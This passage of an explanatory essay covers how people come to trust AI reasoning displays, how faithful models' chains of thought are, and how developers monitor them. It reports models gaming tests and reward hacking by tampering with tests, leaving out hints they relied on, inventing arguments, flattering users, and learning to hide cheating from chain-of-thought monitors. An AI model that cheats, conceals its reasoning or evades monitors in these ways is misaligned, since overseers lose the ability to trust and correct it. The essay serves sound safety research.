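He also quotes a more sceptical user, Ben Stolovitz, who uses language models as "secondary librarians". Stolovitz says they reliably find papers he has missed, but that ChatGPT readily agrees with any premise he gives it and supplies citations to match. So much has been published that a model can find real sources for almost any position. Checking that each link supports its sentence wouldn't reveal this problem, because the missing evidence is on pages the model didn't cite.

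### What visible reasoning does to judgement

Several things may have contributed to Willison's trust at once, including better answers, links and visible searches. Experiments can vary one of these while holding the others fixed.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people act as hiring managers. Each person judged 40 candidates, using ten past hiring decisions as a guide. For the first 20, the person and the AI had the same two ratings, for education and experience. For the other 20, the person also had a rating for personality fit, which counted most towards the correct decision. The researchers told participants that the AI didn't have this rating.

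Participants first decided on their own, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking, one saw a short paragraph of reasoning and one saw a longer version.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, same information | Agreement with the AI, person knows more | Accuracy gained from the extra rating |
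| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

In the second half, when people had good grounds to overrule the AI, showing them its reasoning made them agree with it about 4 points more often. They also gained 2 to 3 points less accuracy from having information the AI lacked. The length of the reasoning barely affected agreement. Waiting time can't explain the effect of the brief version, because the researchers made the group without reasoning wait just as long.

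The loss of accuracy may be smaller than it looks. Chen and colleagues report that visible reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when following the AI was usually sensible. People who saw the reasoning therefore had less room to improve in the second half, which probably explains part of their smaller gain.

The participants also read a model's rewrite of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning, not the original. For the longer version, the researchers told the model to give three reasons supporting the final decision. For the brief one, they kept only the first line of argument that led to it. This would have removed most of the doubts and changes of direction that might have made readers more careful.

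Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used raw reasoning from DeepSeek's R1. They recruited five groups of 25 high-school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve problems from India's hardest engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight of R1's answers, four of which were right, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

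| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the raw reasoning accepted more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, so their judgements improved overall, from 53.8% correct to 60.4%. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right. The results for the one-sided argument, which DeepSeek's V3 wrote after seeing the answer, fit that conclusion better, since people who saw it accepted more of both. However, each figure in the table rests on only about 100 judgements, so a difference of 4 points could easily be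 chance.

Raw reasoning may help partly because it is unpleasant to read. People rated it helpful only 56.5% of the time, compared with 83.0% for the one-sided argument. When they found it helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and were right 56% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 36% and were right 67% of the time. Most of the answers in the second group were wrong, so confusing reasoning was a useful sign of a wrong answer.

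Four related user studies also found that people struggled with raw R1 reasoning. According to *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people found it harder to interpret, more tiring and more frustrating than summaries, explanations written afterwards or reasoning known to be correct. Companies that tidy up the reasoning make it easier to read, but may remove some of the warning signs. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly show summaries, and even the full text may not reflect what produced the answer.

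People who are looking for mistakes in an explanation still miss many of them. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 participants one picture, a description of a situation, and an AI's judgement of whether someone's behaviour was acceptable, with its reasoning. GPT-4V wrote sound explanations, and the researchers then planted one kind of error in some of them. Participants were asked whether the reasoning contained an error, and then rated their agreement and trust.

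| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Trust (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Missing steps were the hardest to notice, since nothing on the page looks wrong. They were also the most common fault when Park and colleagues examined explanations that six models had written without planted errors. Some participants may have noticed that a step was missing but thought it too obvious to need stating.

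People who noticed a planted error gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99. Those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the rating for sound reasoning. Trust also correlated strongly with agreement (0.82), so people may have judged the system mainly by whether they agreed with its verdict. That would be less of a problem in arithmetic than in ethics, where readers usually already have an opinion.

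Confident wording made people less likely to report an error, but it did not make them more trusting. With phrases such as "it is evident that", 40.5% reported an error, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for cautious wording. These averages appear to include the sound explanations. Average trust was 2.70 for both confident and neutral wording, so asking people only how much they trust a model would have missed the effect. People probably notice even fewer errors outside the experiment, where nobody asks them to look for any.

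Visible thinking can also affect trust when there is no problem to solve. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed their habits and feelings with a chatbot that showed either no thinking, emotionally supportive thoughts or thoughts that stressed expertise. The type of display changed how empathetic people found the chatbot and how much they trusted it. The displays were a form of self-presentation, conveying chosen values rather than a model's actual reasoning.

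### Long waits, long explanations and links

A reasoning model often takes longer to reply, and people may treat the delay as a sign of care. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) with 240 people who used GPT-4o for writing tasks or advice. The software held back each reply for 2, 9 or 20 seconds, so the extra time did not improve the answers.

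On a seven-point scale, people rated the replies 5.76 for thoughtfulness after a 2-second wait, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. Usefulness ratings rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9, but trust didn't change significantly. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it to mean the AI was thinking or processing, while 14% suspected a technical problem. Apparent effort therefore seems to improve people's opinion of an answer a little, but this experiment gives no evidence that it makes them trust the information more. Waits of several minutes, which are now common with reasoning models, could have a different effect.

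Long explanations have a clearer effect on confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Smyth, 2024) reports experiments in which people generally overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. Chen and colleagues found no such effect, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because Chen and colleagues compared one paragraph of reasoning with a few, and people made their own decision first.

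A conversational manner can have a similar effect. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by researchers at Penn State and the University of Georgia, in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Chat models are as conversational as reasoning models, so this effect can't explain why someone would trust o3 more than GPT-4o.

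Links can help readers check an answer, but they increase trust even when they are useless for checking. Li and Aral added references to some of their AI answers and found that people trusted those answers more and were more willing to share them. The increase was the same when the references were broken or invented. People who saw references also clicked more and spent longer on the results, but across all the AI answers, people who reported more trust spent less time evaluating what they read.

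These experiments show that presentation alone can raise confidence in an answer, though usually by a modest amount. None of them shows how much of the growth in trust came from each cause. Better results must account for some of it, since later reasoning models made far fewer errors and Willison could check his code by running it.

### How much checking is enough

More trust is reasonable when a model improves, but people can relax faster than the error rate falls. Suppose that a fraction e of n answers is wrong, that the user checks a fraction c of them at random, and that every check finds the error. The number of errors that get through is

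errors passed = n × e × (1 − c)

| Wrong answers in 100 | Answers checked | Errors that get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 80% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 20% | 3.2 |

With the weaker model, the user checks 80 answers and misses two errors. The better model makes fewer than half as many mistakes, but if the user checks only 20 answers, 3.2 errors get through on average. The user could have checked 50 answers and still missed only two errors.

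Checking less may still be the right choice. With the better model, going from 80 checks to 20 lets through 2.4 more errors but saves three hours, at three minutes per check. That is worthwhile when choosing museums to visit but far too risky for medicine doses. Willison's rule of skipping checks only on low-stakes tasks therefore makes sense, provided he can tell beforehand which tasks those are.

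A user with calibrated trust would concentrate on checking the answers most likely to be wrong. If a user of the better model knows that it is weak on, say, recent prices and obscure people, 20 well-chosen checks might find three of the four errors. *When Should I Trust This?* (Augenstein, 2026) found, through interviews and a survey of 1,000 people, that people already check selectively to some extent, and that context affects whether they check. In an experiment on gardening, mathematics and medicine, people were sceptical of the medical answers whatever indicators of reliability came with them.

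The calculation also assumes that checks catch errors, and reading the model's explanation is a poor check. If all four errors come from missing steps and the user notices them as often as Park's participants did, about 2.4 errors get through even when the user reads the reasoning for all 100 answers. Properly checking only half of the answers would let through two on average.

### What improves reliance

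The obvious remedy is to show people how confident the model is. Smyth reports that when explanations were reworded to match the model's internal confidence, people's confidence came closer to the model's and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This works only if the model's confidence tracks whether its answers are right. Otherwise, cautious wording will appear on wrong answers no more often than on right ones.

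Other confidence displays have worked less well. Li and Aral coloured parts of the AI answers to show high or low certainty, and trust fell even when the display included high-certainty passages. The colouring made people more cautious about everything instead of helping them judge which passages to trust. In an experiment with 5,151 participants, Augenstein found that confidence indicators changed people's first impressions, but that people disagreed about what AI confidence meant. The effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Outside an experiment, users often never find out, so they may have only their first impression to go on.

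Lower trust doesn't necessarily change what people do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that breaks an answer about research papers into claims and shows the evidence for each. The 26 participants reported less trust in the model than they did with an ordinary interface (d = 0.44, a little under half a standard deviation), but they relied on its answers about as much. Several were short of time and edited little of what the model gave them. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest change in behaviour.

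In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against the answer. They accepted 46.9% of wrong answers, compared with 54.2% when they saw the answer alone, and also accepted more of the right ones. People shown the raw reasoning were equally accurate overall, at 60.4%, but accepted more wrong answers and rejected fewer right ones.

The model's accuracy affects whether accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones is the bigger problem. Half of the answers in the experiment were wrong. Suppose instead that 950 of 1,000 answers are right and that people accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. With raw reasoning, they would accept about 712 right answers and 27 wrong ones. With arguments on both sides, they would accept about 643 right answers and 23 wrong ones, which is about four fewer wrong answers but also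 about 69 fewer right ones. For an accurate model, two-sided explanations are therefore most useful where accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

Tools for outside checking avoid part of this trade-off because they can bring in new evidence. McVerry reports that verification options helped people become more sceptical of a chatbot's misinformation. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert quoted by Willison, suggests a version that needs no special tool. When Google's AI Mode wrongly treated a well-known fake photograph as real, he asked for the evidence for and against its being real. The question made the model look further, and its reply began without taking a side and concluded that the photo was fake. The original answer had accurately summarised web pages that were wrong, so explaining it more clearly would only have made the error more convincing.

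## Whether the reasoning on display is the real reasoning

Users who read a model's reasoning before accepting its answer usually assume that the reasoning produced the answer. This assumption can be wrong because the model may not write down everything that influenced it, and because most products don't show users what the model wrote.

### The raw chain, the summary and the explanation

The raw chain of thought is the full text a model writes before it answers. A summary is a shorter version of that text, often written by a second model. The explanation in the final answer is what the model writes for the user after it has finished thinking.

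A model looking for the rainfall in July 2023 might write in its raw chain of thought, "This page may describe a typical July, but I can't find a better one." The summary might read "Looking up July rainfall", and the final answer might give the figure with a link, so the doubt would appear only in the raw chain.

In 2024, OpenAI explained why it would hide o1's raw chain of thought. If the chain was faithful and readable, OpenAI could use it to "read the mind" of the model, for example to look for signs that it was manipulating a user. For this reason, OpenAI had not trained the chain to follow policy rules or user preferences, but it didn't want users to directly see a chain without that training. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and admitted that hiding the chain had disadvantages. To make up for them, it taught o1 to repeat useful ideas in its answers and showed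 users a summary of the chain.

Hiding o1's chain of thought did give OpenAI a competitive advantage, because rivals could have trained their own models on it (distillation). But in his 2026 essay, Pachocki writes that OpenAI hid the chain mainly to protect it from "supervision pressure", and that preventing distillation was a secondary reason. The worry is presumably that users would complain about rude or alarming thoughts, and OpenAI would then train the model to write nicer ones. A model trained that way might learn to keep misbehaviour out of its chain while still misbehaving.

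Pachocki wrote this two years after OpenAI decided to hide the chain, and hiding it served both purposes, so the decision doesn't show which mattered more. But if OpenAI had worried only about copying, it would have had no reason to leave the chain untrained, as it says it did.

As of late 2026, none of the three leading US companies gives developers the raw chain of thought. OpenAI can return it in encrypted form for the model to use in later turns, but developers can't read it. Google returns only the final answer from its Gemini models unless a developer asks for summaries. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* states that no setting returns Claude's raw chain. Claude Fable 5.2 and other recent models also omit summaries by default, though developers can request one, which a different model writes. Several of these models may also refuse a request to repeat their reasoning in the answer.

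Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes new limits on how developers can edit conversations that contain Claude's reasoning, and is open about the commercial motive, which is to protect against distillation. Anyone can still read the full chain of thought of a model with downloadable weights, such as R1, so these models are especially useful for research on faithfulness.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can't read a network's true reasons directly, so they plant a reason and check whether the model mentions it. The experiment has four steps:

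1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "a Stanford professor indicates the answer is [A]".
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the model mentions in its chain that it used the hint.

The result is a rate:

faithfulness = switches where the model mentions using the hint / all switches to the hinted option

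If a hint changes 50 answers out of 200 and the model mentions the hint in 20 of those 50, its faithfulness is 20/50, or 40%. The other 150 answers don't count, because nothing shows that the hint affected them. Models also sometimes change their answers without any hint, so researchers may need to correct for those random changes.

In April 2025, Anthropic reported on a test of whether reasoning models mention the hints they are given. It compared the test to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam, then checking whether the student mentions the note. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Some hints were more troubling than a professor's opinion, such as one that told the model it had gained unauthorised access to the system and gave it the answer. Claude mentioned hints of this kind 41% of the time and R1 19%. For both models,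 the chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so the hints weren't left out to save space.

Anthropic hoped that training Claude on harder problems would make its chain of thought more faithful, because the model would have to rely on it more. It rewarded Claude for correct answers to difficult mathematics and coding problems. Faithfulness rose at first but levelled off at 28% on MMLU questions and 20% on GPQA.

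Anthropic also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of questions, but in most of the test settings their reasoning mentioned using the hints less than 2% of the time. Often they made up an argument for the wrong answer instead. For example, if a question asked what increases cancer risk and the hint pointed to fish, a model might argue at length for fish without mentioning the hint.

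An omission doesn't necessarily make the rest of the chain false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a network does much of its computation in parallel, so any account in words has to leave things out, and an explanation that omits the hint may only be incomplete. This fairly describes a chain in which the model weighs the options sensibly and never mentions the professor. It doesn't fit the chain in which the model invented arguments for fish, because those arguments didn't lead the model to its answer.

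### Twelve more models and a problem with the judge

Anthropic tested only two reasoning models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models, with 300 questions from MMLU and the 198 in GPQA Diamond. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. When judging the chains of thought, Young left out one kind of hint, which only changed the order of the options. The other five changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases.

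The average conceals a wide range, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size doesn't explain the differences. Two models with 32 billion parameters each, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, scored 56.3% and 81.0%. The kind of hint also mattered:

| What the hint told the model | Answers it changed | Model acknowledged it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% |
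| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Models most often acknowledged hints that involved breaking the rules and least often acknowledged social pressure. That is a problem for ordinary users, who rarely supply stolen answers but often mention what they or an expert already believe.

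R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests three reasons: the new hints were more explicit, R1 may have changed since the earlier test, and the new judge had a broader idea of what counts as acknowledging a hint. (In both experiments, another language model read the chains and judged them.)

The choice of judge may explain much of the gap. In 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated the experiment on 30 models with wording from Anthropic's paper, using software to do most of the work. Redwood couldn't reproduce Anthropic's figures for R1 when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge. When the much older Claude 3 Opus judged the same chains, R1's faithfulness was close to Anthropic's number. Nobody has reliably labelled the chains by hand, so Redwood can't say which judge is right.

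These rates are hard to measure partly because a model can mention a hint without admitting that it relied on it. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, counted a chain as acknowledging the hint only if it presented the answer as depending on the hint. By that standard, models acknowledged the professor in 53.9% of cases. A cruder method that counted almost any mention gave 97.3%. Models nearly always mentioned the professor but often went on to argue as if they had reached the answer independently. Because the exact rates depend so much on the method, they deserve little weight. Across the experiments, though, models left out real influences fairly often, and some did so far more than others.

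Redwood Research also found that all 30 models acknowledged a hint more often when it was wrong than when it was right, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap came from questions the models could have answered correctly without the hint on another try. After Redwood Research removed those questions, the gap was still 19 points. This is mildly good news for people reading the reasoning, since they most need to know about bad influences.

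For the newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models, Redwood Research could judge only summaries of the reasoning. If a summary doesn't mention the hint, an outsider can't tell whether the model left it out or the summariser dropped it.

The final answer is an even poorer guide to what influenced the model. Young searched the chains and the final answers separately for words connected with each hint, such as "professor" or "grader". On average, models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of chains but only 28.6% of final answers. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93.0% of its chains and none of its answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that they write short answers and leave out most of their reasoning.

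### Steps a model can't skip

Anthropic acknowledged that its experiment had an important limit because the questions weren't hard enough to require a chain of thought. A model can take in "the answer is A" in a single run of the network, so it doesn't need to write anything about it.

The main reply to the hint experiments comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Its August 2025 paper, *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than a report. A model may leave out anything it can do silently, but if a task requires written steps, they have to appear in the chain. Planning an elaborate sabotage probably requires such steps, whereas deferring to a professor's hint doesn't.

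METR's argument is about how difficult the hint is to use. Anthropic's finding that faithfulness was lower on harder questions seems to contradict this but doesn't, because "the answer is A" is just as easy to use on a hard question as on an easy one.

METR therefore wrote 131 clues that ranged from plain statements to small puzzles. One is an email exchange about a brainteaser in which Henry the donkey bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and has 8 inches left. The answer is the pasta's original length plus 4, so the model has to work out 3 + 8 + 4 = 15. METR paired the clues with mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers and the problems weren't multiple choice, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue.

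METR also measured how well each model could solve each clue without writing anything. It then examined 21,272 responses in which the clue was too complex for the model to use silently. The model plausibly failed both to show its steps and to mention the clue in only three of them.

This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". A model might write that it learned in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, and later bring up 16 plus 7. This counts as faithful because the calculation is in the chain of thought, even though the model misstates where the calculation came from. When METR counted responses as faithful only if they mentioned the clue, models weren't reliably faithful even on complex clues.

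The models also needed an unnatural prompt to get them to use the clues. Without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time. The prompt could have made the models mention clues more often than they normally would. METR tried other prompts designed to make models hide their reasoning, and the results held up when the pressure to hide it was modest.

*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot and Hao, 2026) extended an earlier study of Google's Gemini models by comparing simple and complex hints on 11 models. A complex hint might number the letters from A = 0 and say that the answer is the letter (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing that by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which is C.

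With simple hints, every model switched to the hinted option without mentioning the hint more often than it chose that option with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5's figure is presumably based on summaries of its reasoning. With complex hints, the difference was at most 5 points, and models that used the hint worked it out in their visible reasoning. But models seldom followed complex hints. They may have been unable to decode them without writing out the steps, or less inclined to use them, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

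Dhoot and Hao also made models answer immediately, without a chain, to find out which hints required written steps. Nearly every model could decode every kind of hint with a chain, but the results without one varied by model. Most needed written steps for a problem such as (381 × 350) mod 4, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't. (The problem is easier than it looks, because only the last two digits of each number affect the remainder.) All but two models could solve simple logic puzzles without a chain.

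Whether a task requires written reasoning depends on the model as well as the task. A later model may be able to do silently the key steps that a 2025 model had to write out. Even when models could decode a hint silently, they left it out of their written reasoning less than 30% of the time. That is reassuring about current models, but it is only a habit that further training could change.

Changes in design could also reduce what models need to write. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's recurrent depth, which lets the network repeat layers, leaves part of the model's reasoning outside natural language. OpenAI disputes that Astra's reasoning has become hidden. It says that the model writes out its reasoning less often than earlier ones did, but that this wasn't intentional, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Whatever the cause, METR's argument holds only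 while the model still needs to write out its reasoning.

### Breaking a step on purpose

Another way to test whether a model uses its chain is to damage the chain and see what happens to the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They corrupted one step, for example by changing a 2 to a 7, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model could carry the error through to a wrong answer, correct it, or reach the right answer without correcting it.

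These are the results for Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small Google model:

| Test | Accuracy without edits | Corrupted chains that led to a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On GSM8K's school math problems, the model's answers mostly didn't depend on the written steps, since it nearly always answered correctly even when one step was false. On harder tasks, a false step led to a wrong answer much more often. Jia and Mu changed only numbers on GSM8K and mostly wording on the other tests, so they also changed numbers in the multi-step arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard. There, 64.5% of the corrupted chains led to a wrong answer, about 16 times the rate on GSM8K.

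This supports METR's view that models depend on their chains when the work is hard, but a model may also follow a false step because it is uncertain of the answer. Among the MMLU subjects, the rate was highest for "global facts", at 53.7%, and those questions mostly require recall rather than calculation. Some of the edits confidently asserted a wrong answer, which a model may have adopted if it could not reliably recall the fact.

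The test can also underestimate how much a model uses its chain. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, carried fewer errors forward, which Jia and Mu attribute to its checking its own work. A model that rereads a false step and corrects it is using its chain, but the test counts this the same as ignoring the step. All three models tested also have 9 billion parameters or fewer, and the much larger models in commercial products can probably do more reasoning without writing it out.

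*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) also notes that making a task harder or editing the reasoning steps can show that a model relied on its chain of thought, but neither method proves that the model relied on nothing else or that it put all the relevant computation into words.

### What a reader can catch

For some answers, it doesn't matter whether the displayed steps are the real ones. Anthropic's guide has an example in which Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462:

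1071 = 2 × 462 + 147

462 = 3 × 147 + 21

147 = 7 × 21 + 0

Anyone can check these three lines, and if they are right, the answer is 21, regardless of how the network arrived at it. The same applies to a proof, or to a quotation a reader can look up. Displayed steps help readers find arithmetic errors, misread questions, unjustified assumptions and searches for the wrong year.

A faulty step doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, since the model may have reached it some other way. In Jia and Mu's experiment on school problems, about 96% of answers were right despite a planted error. But a reader who finds a faulty step can't rely on that reasoning and needs another reason to accept the answer.

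The displayed steps are much less useful for detecting an influence that can affect the answer without any intermediate reasoning. Suppose a landlord writes, "I think I can keep the deposit. Am I right?" The model may agree because the landlord seems to want it to, and then present a plausible legal argument. Each point may be accurate, but the model may have left out the points in the tenant's favor. Nothing in the text would show that the landlord's opinion influenced the answer.

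An invented fact can be equally hard to spot. A model can produce a false birthday in a single step, so its chain of thought may contain only the date, stated as fact. Asking the model to explain itself afterwards produces a new explanation, which may be no more complete than the original chain.

The more often a model's chains of thought mention real influences on its answers, the more a chain that mentions none should reassure the reader. Suppose something in the prompt swayed 20 of 100 answers, and the chains never mention an influence that wasn't there. If they mention 25% of the real ones, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did, 95 chains mention no influence, and 15 of those answers were still swayed. Reading such a chain therefore lowers the risk only from 20% to 16%. At 70%, roughly the average in Young's experiment, 6 of the 86 answers whose chains mention no influence were swayed, and the risk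 falls to 7%. A chain that does mention an influence is much more informative, since in this example every such answer was swayed.

The landlord can get better evidence by repeating the hint experiment, asking the question in one new conversation without an opinion and in another as if from the tenant. If the verdict changes to favor whoever is asking, the asker's opinion probably decided it, whatever reasons the model gave. A single change could be chance, so each version is worth trying a few times.

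METR's argument is more useful to the company that runs the model than to this user. When a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning, the important steps have to appear in the raw chain, but the summary can omit them, and usually only the company can read both.

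## What developers learn by monitoring the reasoning

A company can read its own models' raw chains of thought, but a popular model produces far more of them each day than people could read. Developers therefore use a second language model, called a monitor, to read them and flag misconduct. OpenAI's figures for deception in ordinary conversations with o3 and gpt-5-thinking came from such a monitor.

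### A second model reads along

Software collects a record of the monitored model's work, including the user's request, the chain of thought, the tool calls and the final answer. It puts some or all of this record into the monitor's prompt, with a description of what to look for, such as cheating on a test. The monitor replies with a verdict or a score. Depending on the reply, the software may do nothing, stop the model or alert a person.

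A model might add up eleven monthly sales files and not mention that the twelfth wouldn't open. A monitor that sees only the final report would see nothing wrong. If the chain of thought contains "December won't open, so I'll total the rest", the monitor can compare it with the report and flag the omission. The tool calls would also show the failed attempt, but it might be one of hundreds of calls, and they wouldn't show whether the model had noticed the failure.

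OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025) tested how much reading a model's chain of thought helps a monitor detect misbehavior. GPT-4o monitored a reasoning model of the same class as o1 while OpenAI was training it. The reasoning model received partly finished programs and had to make all their tests pass. It could do this by finishing the programs or by tampering with the tests, a form of reward hacking.

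One monitor saw only the model's edits and commands, while another also saw its chain of thought. The monitor that saw the chain of thought caught far more of the cheating and missed almost nothing that the other caught. The model often stated its plan outright, in phrases such as "Let's hack". Twice during training, it found a trick that worked in nearly every task, and the cheating rate rose sharply until the staff noticed and fixed the bugs.

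GPT-4o was a much weaker programmer than the model it monitored, so a monitor doesn't have to be as skilled as the other model if that model writes down what it is doing. OpenAI expects the chain of thought to matter more as the work gets more complex, because a deliberate bug in 10,000 lines of new code is very hard to find from the code alone.

### Why developers keep rewards off the chain

OpenAI tried lowering a model's reward whenever a monitor flagged its chain for cheating. The model completed more tasks honestly and cheated less than a model trained without the penalty. But it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating because the chain no longer revealed it. The monitor had access only to the chain, so one that could also check the model's edits could have caught some of these cases.

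The GRPO formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task it can't yet do properly. In five it fails without cheating, and in three it passes the tests by cheating. In two of those three, its chain of thought states that it is cheating.

| Attempts | Advantage, tests only | Advantage, with a one-point penalty for flagged chains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 honest failures | −0.77 | −0.38 |
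| 2 cheats the chain admits | +1.29 | −0.38 |
| 1 cheat the chain doesn't mention | +1.29 | +2.65 |

Without the penalty, training strengthens all three cheats equally, but the monitor can still detect most of them. With the penalty, training strengthens only the cheat that the reasoning doesn't mention. An honest solution would earn the same reward as that cheat, which explains why the penalty also increased honest work. The penalty helps only to the extent that the model can find honest solutions.

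The penalty also makes the monitor an unreliable measure of how often the model cheats. Suppose that before the penalty, 40 of 100 attempts cheat and the monitor flags 36 of them. Afterwards, 20 of 100 cheat and the monitor flags one. The developer sees flags fall by 97% and has no easy way to find out that cheating has only halved.

This is the argument for the rule that developers should not reward or penalise a model for the content of its chain of thought. OpenAI recommends against strong pressure of this kind and urges extreme caution even with light pressure. A company can leave the original chain alone and show users a summary instead, as OpenAI does. Not every developer has followed the rule; DeepSeek's safety reward for R1, for example, scored the reasoning as well as the answer.

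In July 2025, researchers from several organisations, including Yoshua Bengio, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper that calls the readable chain a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. In an argument similar to METR's, they say that severe harm, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, probably takes more planning than a model can do without writing. They accept that monitors will miss some misconduct. They ask developers to consider how each training or design decision affects what the chain reveals, since the rule against rewarding the chain doesn't protect it from everything. For instance, a length limit encourages a model to write less even if no one judges what it writes.

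The rule is also easy to break by accident. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had graded chains of thought in some training runs, contrary to its policy. The error affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two smaller models, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

An outside reviewer largely accepted this, writing in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's September 2026 model, says that Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake, and suggests this as one possible reason why Claude models used to have much more control over their chains of thought than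 OpenAI's models did.

### How to score monitorability

Developers need a way to measure monitorability before they can say it has fallen. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) presented 13 tests covering 24 settings. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a particular property of the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. By this definition, the chain of thought only has to contain enough evidence for the monitor to get the answer right, and doesn't have to be a faithful account of everything in the network. Monitorability also depends on the monitor, since one that can't read French can't use a chain written in French, however faithful it is.

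The main difficulty is knowing the right answer, and each kind of test solves it in a different way:

- An intervention test changes one thing in the prompt, such as adding a patient's opinion to a health question, and measures whether the model's behaviour changes. The monitor then has to find evidence that the addition influenced the model. The hint experiments work this way.
- A process test uses a problem with only a few possible solutions. If a mathematics problem can be solved only with certain theorems and the model gets it right, the monitor should be able to find one of those theorems in the chain.
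- An outcome-property test uses behaviour that the researchers can check directly. If a coding task is impossible and all its tests pass anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should find signs of it.

In intervention tests, the researchers tell the monitor that the prompt contained the addition even when it didn't. The monitor therefore can't score well by assuming that every model that saw the patient's opinion followed it.

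The score is the monitor's true positive rate (the share of real cases it flags) multiplied by its true negative rate (the share of innocent cases it does not flag).

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

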